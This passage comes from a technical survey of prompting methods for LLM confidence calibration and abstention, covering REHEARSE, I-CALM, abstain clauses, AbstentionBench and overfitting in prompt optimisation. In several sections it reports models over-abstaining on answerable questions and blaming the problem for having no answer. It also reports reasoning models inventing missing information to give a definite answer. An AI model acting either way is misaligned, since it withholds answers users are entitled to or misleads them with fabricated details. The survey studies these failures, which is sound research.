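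Each round in the record also includes the model's accuracy and average confidence so far, and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." In one example, Llama 3.1 8B finished the game with 65% accuracy and an average confidence of 83%. The printed rounds include the answer letters but not the questions, so a model reading such a record can learn that its confidence was 18 points too high overall, but can't easily learn which kinds of question it gets wrong.

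### How much of the gain comes from the record

Fang and colleagues tested four models on MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, with 500 questions from each and five runs. REHEARSE lowered average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. But it adds two things to the plain prompt, the record and the instruction to reason first, and their ablation tests each alone:

| Average of 12 results | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
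|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both (REHEARSE) | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Reasoning alone accounts for 0.145 of the 0.181 fall in ECE, or about 80%. It lowers ECE largely because the model gets more answers right. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 12.8% of the questions right when it answered immediately and 85.1% when it reasoned first, and its ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.133.

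GSM8K distorts the averages, because few people would ask a model to solve its problems without reasoning. Without GSM8K, the average ECE is 0.273 for the plain prompt, 0.233 with the record, 0.221 with reasoning and 0.177 with both. On these eight results, the record helps nearly as much as reasoning, and the two effects are roughly additive.

A constant forecast that always gave the model's average accuracy on the benchmark would have an average Brier score of about 0.150 for the answers given with reasoning alone and 0.153 for those given with REHEARSE. The models' stated confidence scored worse than this by 0.026 with reasoning alone and by 0.013 with REHEARSE, so the record removed about half of the remaining gap. REHEARSE matched or slightly beat the constant forecast in eight of the 12 results, while most of the RPT results did not.

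When the models reasoned first, adding the record did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.677 with both and 0.692 with reasoning alone. This would be expected if the record mostly shows how overconfident the model is on average, because lowering every confidence by the same amount reduces overconfidence without changing the ranking.

The record's effect is easiest to isolate in OpenAI's o3-mini, because that model reasons before answering anyway and the extra instruction changed little. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the record lowered o3-mini's ECE from 0.101 to 0.080 and left its accuracy at 87.1%. Its Brier score improved only from 0.112 to 0.109, and its AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684. Most leading models now reason by default, so a modest gain like this is probably a better guide than the headline result to how the record would affect them.

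The record can also make a well-calibrated model less calibrated. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-20B had an ECE of 0.011 with the plain prompt and 0.049 with the record. TruthfulQA's questions elicit common misconceptions, so a model can look overconfident in the game even if it is well calibrated on arithmetic.

More rounds did not reliably help. Fang and colleagues varied the length of the game for two models on two benchmarks:

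| ECE by number of rounds | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.324 | 0.353 | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.290 |
| Gemma 3 27B, GSM8K | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Ten rounds gave the lowest ECE in three of the four cases, but results from short games varied more between runs. For Gemma on MMLU-Pro, the standard deviation between runs was 0.079 with ten rounds and 0.028 with 100. A model that is right 65% of the time will often get five or eight out of ten, so a short record can be quite misleading about its accuracy. However, a record of 50 rounds adds between 1,500 and 3,000 tokens to every question.

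### The points may not matter much

Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler score, which they call symmetric. With $k$ options, a right answer earns $c - 1/k$ and a wrong one loses the same amount. They describe this score as strictly proper, but it isn't. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected score is

$$q\Bigl(c-\frac{1}{k}\Bigr) - (1-q)\Bigl(c-\frac{1}{k}\Bigr) = (2q-1)\Bigl(c-\frac{1}{k}\Bigr)$$

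This is linear in $c$, so the best strategy is to choose an extreme value of $c$, as with the linear reward discussed earlier. In the overview, Critch makes the same point about a linear score for the original game, where the best strategy is "to always say 99%" for the likelier option.

If the models were working out how to earn the most points, the symmetric score should have pushed their confidence to the extremes and ruined their calibration. It did nothing of the kind:

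| ECE | Plain prompt | REHEARSE, log score | REHEARSE, symmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.570 | 0.329 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.833 | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.281 |
| Gemma 3 27B, GSM8K | 0.689 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

The log score was slightly better in all four comparisons, but three of the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, and the largest is about as large as that variation. The 2025 version of the method showed a similar pattern with a different symmetric score, which is also improper. That score lowered ECE for all four Llama and Qwen models on both benchmarks, but the log-based score did better in six of the eight cases.

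The most likely explanation is that the models respond to the feedback in the record rather than to the incentive, though this is an inference from the results and not Fang and colleagues' own conclusion. Whichever score is used, the record gives the model's accuracy, its average confidence and a verdict on whether it is overconfident, and the prompt asks it to adjust. The points add little to that. Removing the points but keeping the verdict would test this explanation, as would keeping the points but removing the verdict and the averages. If the explanation is right, a single sentence giving the model's past accuracy and average confidence might work about as well as a record of 50 rounds, and it would be much shorter.

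REHEARSE only includes the score as text in the model's prompt. Proper scores would still matter in a prompt search, where the program uses the score to choose the prompt.

REHEARSE needs no labels from the benchmark it is tested on, but its game uses a labelled answer in each of its 50 rounds. Fang and colleagues describe the method as needing no supervision, and for that reason they do not compare it with recalibration, which requires labelled answers. Doing without benchmark labels is an advantage when nobody has labelled the new questions, but it also means that the record may describe a different kind of task.

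### An independent test with past outcomes

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from past outcomes when the stakes are money rather than points. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Before each one, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Each accepted contract earned $1 if the model succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

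In this test, unlike in REHEARSE, the models gave their confidence before attempting the task rather than after answering, and the prompt included the earlier contracts in full, along with the model's own code and the result. The prompt therefore showed what kind of task the model had failed.

Even so, most models became only slightly better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones over the nine contracts, and several smaller models got worse. GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less overconfident, but after failing half the time, every model still estimated its chance of success at more than 50%.

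Some models changed their decisions much more than their estimates. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts rather than choosing better ones.

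## Optimising when the model abstains

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model could turn down work it expected to fail. A model that answers questions can similarly *abstain* by replying "I don't know". Whether it should abstain depends on its chance of being right and on how bad a wrong answer would be. A search for a good abstention prompt therefore needs a score that penalises wrong answers accordingly.

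### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so $t$ is the threshold above which answering is worthwhile. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. In the contract experiment, the penalty for a failure equalled the reward for a success, so the threshold was 50%.

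Some schemes also reward the model for abstaining. If a right answer scores $a$, a wrong one loses $b$ and abstaining scores $c$, answering has the higher expected score when the probability $q$ that the answer is right is above $(b+c)/(a+b)$.

*Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers. It has to be reported with the error rate on those answers, because a model can nearly always lower that rate by answering less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, since the second might also reach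 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident answers.

The payoff can at least show which model is more useful for a given penalty for errors. At $t = 0.75$, the first model scores 0.05 points per question and the second scores 0.48. The first model scores higher once $t$ is above about 0.89.

A model that can abstain can err by giving a wrong answer or by withholding a right one. Simpler scores ignore one or the other. If only right answers count, as with ordinary accuracy, an abstention never scores higher than a guess, so the score does not favour keeping an instruction to abstain. If the score only subtracts points for wrong answers, a prompt that makes the model refuse every question gets a perfect result.

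*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) includes an example of the first problem. GEPA optimised a prompt for programming tasks whose descriptions left out details the tests required. The resulting prompt instructed GPT-4.1-mini to treat each task as possibly ambiguous and infer the most likely expected behaviour, but the model still failed because it couldn't determine what the missing arguments were for. Abstention improved when the models instead received a system prompt containing automatically evolved guidelines, which helped them recognise incomplete requests.

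Optimisers sometimes keep an abstention rule even when it doesn't improve their score. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) started from prompts with several unscored requirements, including one to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the context didn't contain enough information. It ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, another optimiser that uses written criticism, and scored them on whether answers matched the reference exactly. On question answering, the key phrase of a requirement survived in 61 of 63 cases. But new instructions that push for an answer can weaken a rule that stays in the prompt, so the model's behaviour has to be tested too.

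### Abstain clauses

The early experiments added a fixed sentence or paragraph to the prompt. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, wrote 2,900 multiple-choice questions with "I Don't Know/None of the Above" as one of five options. In half of them, they replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so abstaining was the right reply. They compared a standard prompt, an "abstain clause" that warned of the consequences of errors, and an "extreme abstain clause" that added emotional pressure, including the line "If you make mistakes, I will be imprisoned and fined". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reused the extreme clause for questions with images.

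These are results for the 900 questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition. The last column is separate arithmetic from the published abstention rates:

| | Clause | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 48.0% | 32.8% | 8% |
| | Abstain | 42.6% | 50.8% | 17% |
| | Extreme | 38.4% | 62.2% | 31% |
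| Mistral 7B | Standard | 25.7% | 3.5% | 1% |
| | Abstain | 20.0% | 35.5% | 27% |
| | Extreme | 15.5% | 45.1% | 35% |

The clauses made both models abstain much more often, but only slightly more selectively. With the extreme clause, GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate rose by 29 percentage points on unanswerable questions and by 23 on answerable ones. It would have got many of those answerable questions wrong, so abstaining on those was still the better choice. Mistral 7B's rates rose by 42 and 33 points, respectively. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes the general pattern in these experiments as substantial gains for large models and limited gains for small ones.

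At a threshold of 0.75, the extreme clause would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from about −1.43 to −0.84 points per question. This is a large improvement, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0.

An abstention clause can also mix up two reasons to abstain, being unsure of the answer and having no correct option to choose. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) separates them by using either "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" or "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". If a model is quite certain that all the options are wrong, only the second instruction applies.

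### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that no model should answer definitively. Reasons to abstain include false premises, missing information, outdated knowledge and dependence on personal opinion. One question asks for a dog's prednisone dose at 5 mg per kg without giving the dog's weight.

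The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on some datasets to nearly zero on one about medical cases, and larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

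A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without much loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The judge that classified replies as abstentions or not agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little.

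The closest work to iterative optimisation of abstention also concerns unanswerable questions. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) used GEPA to optimise system prompts for questions that may contain a false assumption, where the model should correct the assumption or decline to answer. They optimised one prompt on false-assumption questions alone and another on a mix of these and normal questions. They also tested several methods that don't optimise the prompt.

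In almost all settings, the methods that were better at handling false assumptions were worse at handling normal questions, because they "corrected" things that were true. Part of the reason is that the models are poor at checking assumptions, so an instruction to check every assumption makes them rely on a weak skill. On questions about cancer, for example, Gemini 3 Flash without reference passages rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones.

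False assumptions are fairly rare in real questions, so an optimisation set made up mostly of unanswerable questions will tend to produce a prompt that objects too often. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found false assumptions in about 13% of a sample of 100 real user questions. At that rate, a loss of 0.15 points on normal questions cancels a gain of 1 point on questions with false assumptions. When they weighted the results by that rate, just asking the question, with no mention of false assumptions, scored best.

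### I-CALM

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, studied questions that do have answers, where the model should abstain only if it probably doesn't know them. Their prompt, which they published in April 2026, has three components:

- It asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, to four decimal places.
- It announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". By the formula above, answering pays if the chance of being right is above 1.4/2, or 70%.
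- It lists five principles in the system prompt, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

If the model says "I don't know", it must also give its best guess and its confidence in that guess. The user wouldn't see the guess, but it lets the researchers check whether the model withheld a right answer or a wrong one. They summarise the result as the share of all wrong answers that the model withheld, plus the share of all right answers that it gave, minus 1. A model that abstains at random scores about 0, and one that withholds every wrong answer and gives every right one scores 1.

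The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning. One alternative prompt merely allowed the model to say "I don't know". Another asked for confidence, and the program then kept the most confident answers until coverage matched I-CALM's. The last column below is separate arithmetic and gives the average score under I-CALM's own payoffs:

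| | Method | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
| | Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% | 0.37 |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 100% | 44.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.11 |
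| | "I don't know" allowed | 70% | 32.5% | 47% | 84% | 0.36 |
| | Confidence cut-off | 71% | 33.0% | 48% | 85% | 0.36 |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 50% | 88% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96% | 68.3% | 5% | 100% | −0.34 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 1% | 0.40 |
| | Confidence cut-off | 45% | 57.1% | 64% | 64% | 0.16 |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 69% | 81% | 0.21 |

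I-CALM clearly helped all three models compared with asking a plain question. Simply allowing "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, and made Llama refuse almost everything. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved their summary measure by an average of 28.7% over the confidence cut-off, but the result was 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini and 78% better for Llama.

The payoffs are less favourable. Always saying "I don't know" would earn 0.40 points per question, more than I-CALM earned with any of the models. Beating that score requires more than 70% of the answers given to be right, and with I-CALM only 64.5%, 67.8% and 48.5% were. For GPT-5 mini, the prompt that simply permitted "I don't know" passed 70% and earned the most points, but the model withheld more than half of the right answers.

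I-CALM can still be useful to someone who wants more answers and treats the announced payoffs as a way to influence the model rather than as a statement of how bad errors really are. But the models did not follow the payoffs they were given, and a search that scored prompts by those payoffs would have selected a different prompt.

### What each part of I-CALM does

Zong and colleagues removed one component at a time with GPT-5 mini:

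| | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | Summary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| No payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| No confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| No principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

When the prompt did not ask for confidence, the model abstained on three quarters of the questions, including many it would have answered correctly. Yet this prompt scored highest of the four under the announced payoffs, at about 0.42 points per question. The summary measure and the payoff can rank prompts differently because the summary measure does not include the penalty for an error.

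Each of the five principles, though general, lowered the error rate on its own, from 41.8% to between 36.5% and 39.5%. The most effective was to make no assumptions without evidence.

The size of the payoffs hardly mattered. When Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and kept the other payoffs fixed, GPT-5 mini's coverage should have fallen steadily:

| Reward for abstaining | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
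|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering pays above | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Coverage | 58.9% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 60.5% |

They also tried extreme values, apparently without the principles. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points, which moves the threshold to over 99%, left the error rate at about 42%. Rewarding abstention with 40 points lowered it to 28.5%. At that reward the model should never answer, yet it still gave about two thirds of its right answers. The announced payoffs seem to work as a general hint that abstaining is acceptable, rather than as numbers the model calculates with.

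I-CALM also improved calibration. GPT-5 mini's Brier score over all questions, including the withheld guesses, was 0.186, compared with 0.218 for the prompt that only asked for confidence. A constant forecast of 45%, the model's accuracy, would score 0.248, so the model's confidence was informative. Gemini's score of 0.326 and Llama's of 0.423 were much worse than a constant forecast.

In 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, the full prompt scored better on the summary measure than versions without the principles or the abstention reward. Results on hard questions were still poor. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 74% of the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, and 87% of those answers were wrong.

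### Abstention as a reaction to the prompt

A model can also abstain too much because of how the question is presented. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% on the harder of the two datasets. The same change had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

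The wording of the abstention option didn't matter much, as the models chose "Cerulean" or "Triangular" nearly as often as "Unknown". In one reply, a model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When asked why they had abstained, the models blamed the problem in at least 94.6% of cases, saying it had no answer, although every problem had one.

Ling and colleagues then gave the models the same problems without the extra option, and the models got about 66% right. They conclude that the models could answer and that the abstention was a bias. But guessing would get 50%, so the result can be read another way. With a threshold of 0.5, answering would earn an average of 0.32 points per problem, so abstaining was a mistake. At 0.75, answering would lose an average of 0.36, so abstaining was right. The prompt gave no threshold for how confident the models had to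 be to answer.

A small change of format can shift the abstention rate by tens of percentage points. An optimiser model that adds an "Unknown" option while tidying the output format could greatly change coverage as a side effect, and the cause would not be clear from accuracy alone.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

A model whose confidence is informative could in principle abstain whenever that confidence falls below the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost anything from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

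The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini stated 67% confidence on average. Penalties of 10 or more make answering worthwhile only when confidence is at least 91%, and at those penalties only 26% of the model's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. An instruction to use the confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

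Wang, Zhou and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions to answer or abstain and had a program apply the threshold to their stated confidence. All ten models scored better. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.537 to −0.087 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high.

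Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found evidence in the other direction in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then offered that option in a second run. Low confidence in the first run, whether stated or measured by token probabilities, predicted abstention in the second. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it.

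The models also responded when the prompt gave an explicit threshold and told them to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and abstain if the rating was too low. This may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, because Kumaran and colleagues supplied the threshold, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work it out. A model can also abstain mostly on its least confident answers but still abstain far too rarely for the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, which fits the general pattern of rare abstention that Wang, Zhou and colleagues found.

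It seems safer for a prompt to state the threshold than the penalty, and safer still to apply the threshold outside the model. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) make a similar case for applying it outside the model. They train a model only to answer accurately, and a separate program withholds answers whose estimated confidence is below the threshold. When answering the same share of questions, this system had an error rate between 1.5 and 9.4 percentage points lower on average than those of three methods that train the model itself to abstain. The threshold can also be changed without retraining. However, their best version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, so it can't be used with a commercial model that returns only text.

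### Using the payoff in an optimisation loop

No published method seems to revise an abstention prompt over several rounds using a payoff for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. I-CALM's prompt was written by hand, and the GEPA experiments on false assumptions scored how well the model corrected the question. The nearest precedent for such a payoff is *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), which uses GEPA to screen scientific papers for relevance. It gives full credit for a correct decision, partial credit for keeping an irrelevant paper and none for missing a relevant one, because missing a relevant paper is the worse error.

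The general loop could use an abstention payoff in the same way. The following is a construction from the parts described so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Choose $t$ from the real cost of an error, for example 0.75, and state it in the seed prompt as the confidence needed to answer.
2. Run the target model on the optimisation set. Ask for a confidence every time, and for a best guess after each abstention.
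3. Score each reply as +1, 0 or −3. Count any definite answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, and include such questions only about as often as users ask them.
4. Show the optimiser model examples of both mistakes, wrong answers given and right guesses withheld, along with coverage and the error rate.
5. After several rounds, choose the prompt with the best average payoff on the development set.
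6. Run it once on the test set, and compare it with always abstaining, always answering, and the seed prompt with a cut-off applied to its stated confidence.

Always abstaining is a baseline that is easy to forget and can be hard to beat. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. It worked well on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open, a set of questions from search engine users, it scored lower than always abstaining. If no prompt scores above 0 at the chosen threshold, the model isn't accurate enough for the task, and requiring a minimum coverage would hide this.

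Large penalties also make the score noisy. Suppose that with a given prompt, the model answers 60% of questions and gets 85% of those right. At $t = 0.75$ the prompt scores 0.24 points per question, with a standard error of about 0.06 on 300 questions. Two or three extra mistakes could change which of two similar prompts scores higher.

The payoff is a poor measure of calibration because it depends only on whether the model answers. A model that states 76% confidence for every answer it gives scores the same as one that distinguishes 80% from 99%. The alternative is to optimise the prompt for stated confidence, using a proper score such as the Brier score, and have a program decide when to abstain. One prompt would then work for every threshold, while a prompt fitted to a payoff has to be optimised again whenever the penalty for an error changes.

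## Why optimised prompts fail outside their benchmark

A prompt that scores best on the development set often does worse on new questions, whether the search optimised accuracy, calibration or an abstention payoff. The four main causes are luck in the winning score, test questions that influenced the search, new questions that differ from those used in the search, and changes to the target model. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy or a similar task score. Researchers have tested much less often whether calibration transfers, although confidence numbers can become inaccurate even when the rest of a prompt still works.

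### Selection noise

Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and a program scores each on 123 questions, the size of the development set that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used for LiveBench-Math. If the score on each question varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently for each prompt, a prompt's average has a standard error of 0.018. The best of ten such averages is expected to be 1.54 standard errors too high:

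$$1.54 \times \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{123}} \approx 0.028$$

The winning prompt therefore looks about 0.028 better than it is. That is twice the largest Brier score improvement that Schoenegger and colleagues got from 37 wording changes. The gap rises to 0.045 with 100 prompts and falls to 0.018 with ten prompts and 300 questions.

Researchers usually test every prompt on the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. A hard question lowers every prompt's score, so it has little effect on which prompt scores highest. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$ across questions, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 0.014. But if the 123 questions happen to be easy, all ten prompts will look better than they are.

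*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between apparent and real gains. It used GEPA to optimise the two prompts of a system in which one model plans a report and another searches for sources. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and mostly measures whether the citations support the claims, but a report with a wrong answer scores 0. The development set had 24 tasks. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics, and none of those topics appeared in the other sets.

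In the main run, the best prompt raised the reward from 0.672 to 0.874 on the development set, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test set. The gain of 0.079 is real, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107, but it is much smaller than the apparent gain of 0.202. Two more runs with different random seeds had the same problem to different degrees:

| Gain in reward | Development set | Test set |
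|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second run | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third run | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Luck could explain much of this. The reward for a single task had a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the first run compared seven prompts on 24 tasks. If the prompts had been equally good and their scores independent, the top scorer would have looked about 0.08 better than it was. The seed prompt also happened to score 0.030 lower on the development set than on the test set, which made the improvement look larger.

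Memorisation is a less likely explanation, even though nearly half the words in the winning prompt were questions and answers that the optimiser model had copied from the optimisation set. The development set covered different topics, so these answers could hardly have raised the score there. They didn't clearly help on the 24 questions they came from either. The reward on those questions rose by 0.090, about as much as on new topics, and the score for correct answers stayed at 0.92. With so few questions, a moderate benefit is still possible.

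*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found a similar gap in accuracy across five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the development set and 5.2 points on the test set. Some of the gap may come from overfitting rather than luck, because the optimiser model also read the development questions.

They also tracked which answers changed. In one task, GPT-4.1 mini had to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence rules. The optimised prompt raised its accuracy on the development set from 76% to 96%, but on the test set its right answers rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49. The new prompt corrected seven answers but made six others wrong. This also matters for calibration, because a confidence rule that suited the old errors may not suit the new ones.

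### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test questions reaches the search. Mitra and Mahmud tested an extreme case on the hearsay task, using an earlier version of their optimiser. The seed prompt got 44 of 64 test questions right (68.8%). Optimising without those questions raised the score to 47 (73.4%). Giving the optimiser model the same 64 questions as feedback raised it to 61 (95.3%).

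This was a single run, but a difference of 14 questions is too large to be explained by chance. A prompt that also told the model to state 95% confidence would have looked almost perfectly calibrated on these questions. If its accuracy on new questions were 73%, it would be overconfident by 22 points.

The hearsay task was scored only on the answer, while the research agent was also scored on citations. The agent gained little from copied answers, probably because it already got most answers right and lost points mainly on citations.

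Test questions can also leak into the choice of prompt even if the optimiser model is never shown them. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) reports such a case in the classification of sentences from medical abstracts. The study used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes and a program tests them, to search 29 prompts for accuracy and calibration. The search scored each prompt on 100 examples from the test split, using BioMistral, a medical version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One prompt was chosen for calibration and one for accuracy.

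The search used test examples and a faulty preliminary scorer, which could leave out a label's first token when calculating its probability. Rasmussen and Qin later fixed the scorer and moved development to other data, but they didn't choose the prompts again, so they describe the results with these prompts as exploratory.

The corrected evaluation used 2,000 test sentences and took confidence from the model's probabilities for the five possible labels, not from stated confidence. The labels are between three and five tokens long, so there are two common ways to score them: adding up the log probabilities of the tokens, or averaging them. The choice determined which prompt looked better calibrated:

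| ECE | Summed, calibration prompt | Summed, accuracy prompt | Averaged, calibration prompt | Averaged, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.117 | 0.104 | 0.259 | 0.296 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.270 | 0.211 | 0.041 | 0.157 |
| Mistral base model | 0.159 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.183 |

The prompt chosen for calibration had a higher ECE than the prompt chosen for accuracy for all three models with summed scores, but a lower ECE with averaged scores. Compressed versions of the models showed the same reversal. For BioMistral, the accuracy prompt had the better Brier score under both scoring methods.

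We can't tell how much the leakage contributed, because there was no clean search for comparison. Even if all 100 search examples were among the 2,000 test sentences, they would make up only 5% of the test set, so their direct effect on the final scores was probably small. The more important problem is that the search optimised one measure of confidence while the evaluation used others. The same mismatch could occur with stated confidence, for example if a program changed how it extracts the number from a reply.

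### Rules that are too narrow

Even a clean test set from the same benchmark can't show how a prompt will do on other kinds of questions. Prompts tend to grow during optimisation, as in RPT, and *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the added rules also tend to become narrower. In a prompt for counting objects, for example, an instruction to list every item before counting is useful for any question, while a rule that tomatoes are vegetables is useful only when the question mentions tomatoes.

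They combine the two problems in one quantity, which they call representational inefficiency:

$$I(p) = |p| \times \bigl(1 - \bar{s}(p)\bigr)$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the prompt in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules, from 0 for a rule that is never relevant to 1 for one that always is. A prompt of 100 tokens with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 10, and one of 400 tokens with a scope of 0.5 has an inefficiency of 200. No program can measure scope exactly, so TextReg uses a language model's judgement instead. Each round has three stages:

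1. The optimiser model sorts proposed corrections into general rules, patches for particular cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. A record of earlier rules helps it recognise corrections that keep coming up.
2. It compares the latest prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, or its rules have become narrower, it writes advice on how to shorten or generalise them.
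3. It rewrites the prompt to make the needed corrections, following that advice where it can do so without losing them.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. One type of puzzle involves working out the order of the objects, and the other involves tracking where each object ends up after a series of swaps. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, a version of TextGrad that penalised long prompts, and DLPO (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), whose instructions to the optimiser model include simplifying sentences and deleting redundant ones. Because TextReg normally makes about twice as many optimiser calls as TextGrad, they also let TextGrad make slightly more calls than TextReg.

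| Accuracy (%), average of four models | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, more calls | TextGrad, length penalty | DLPO | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
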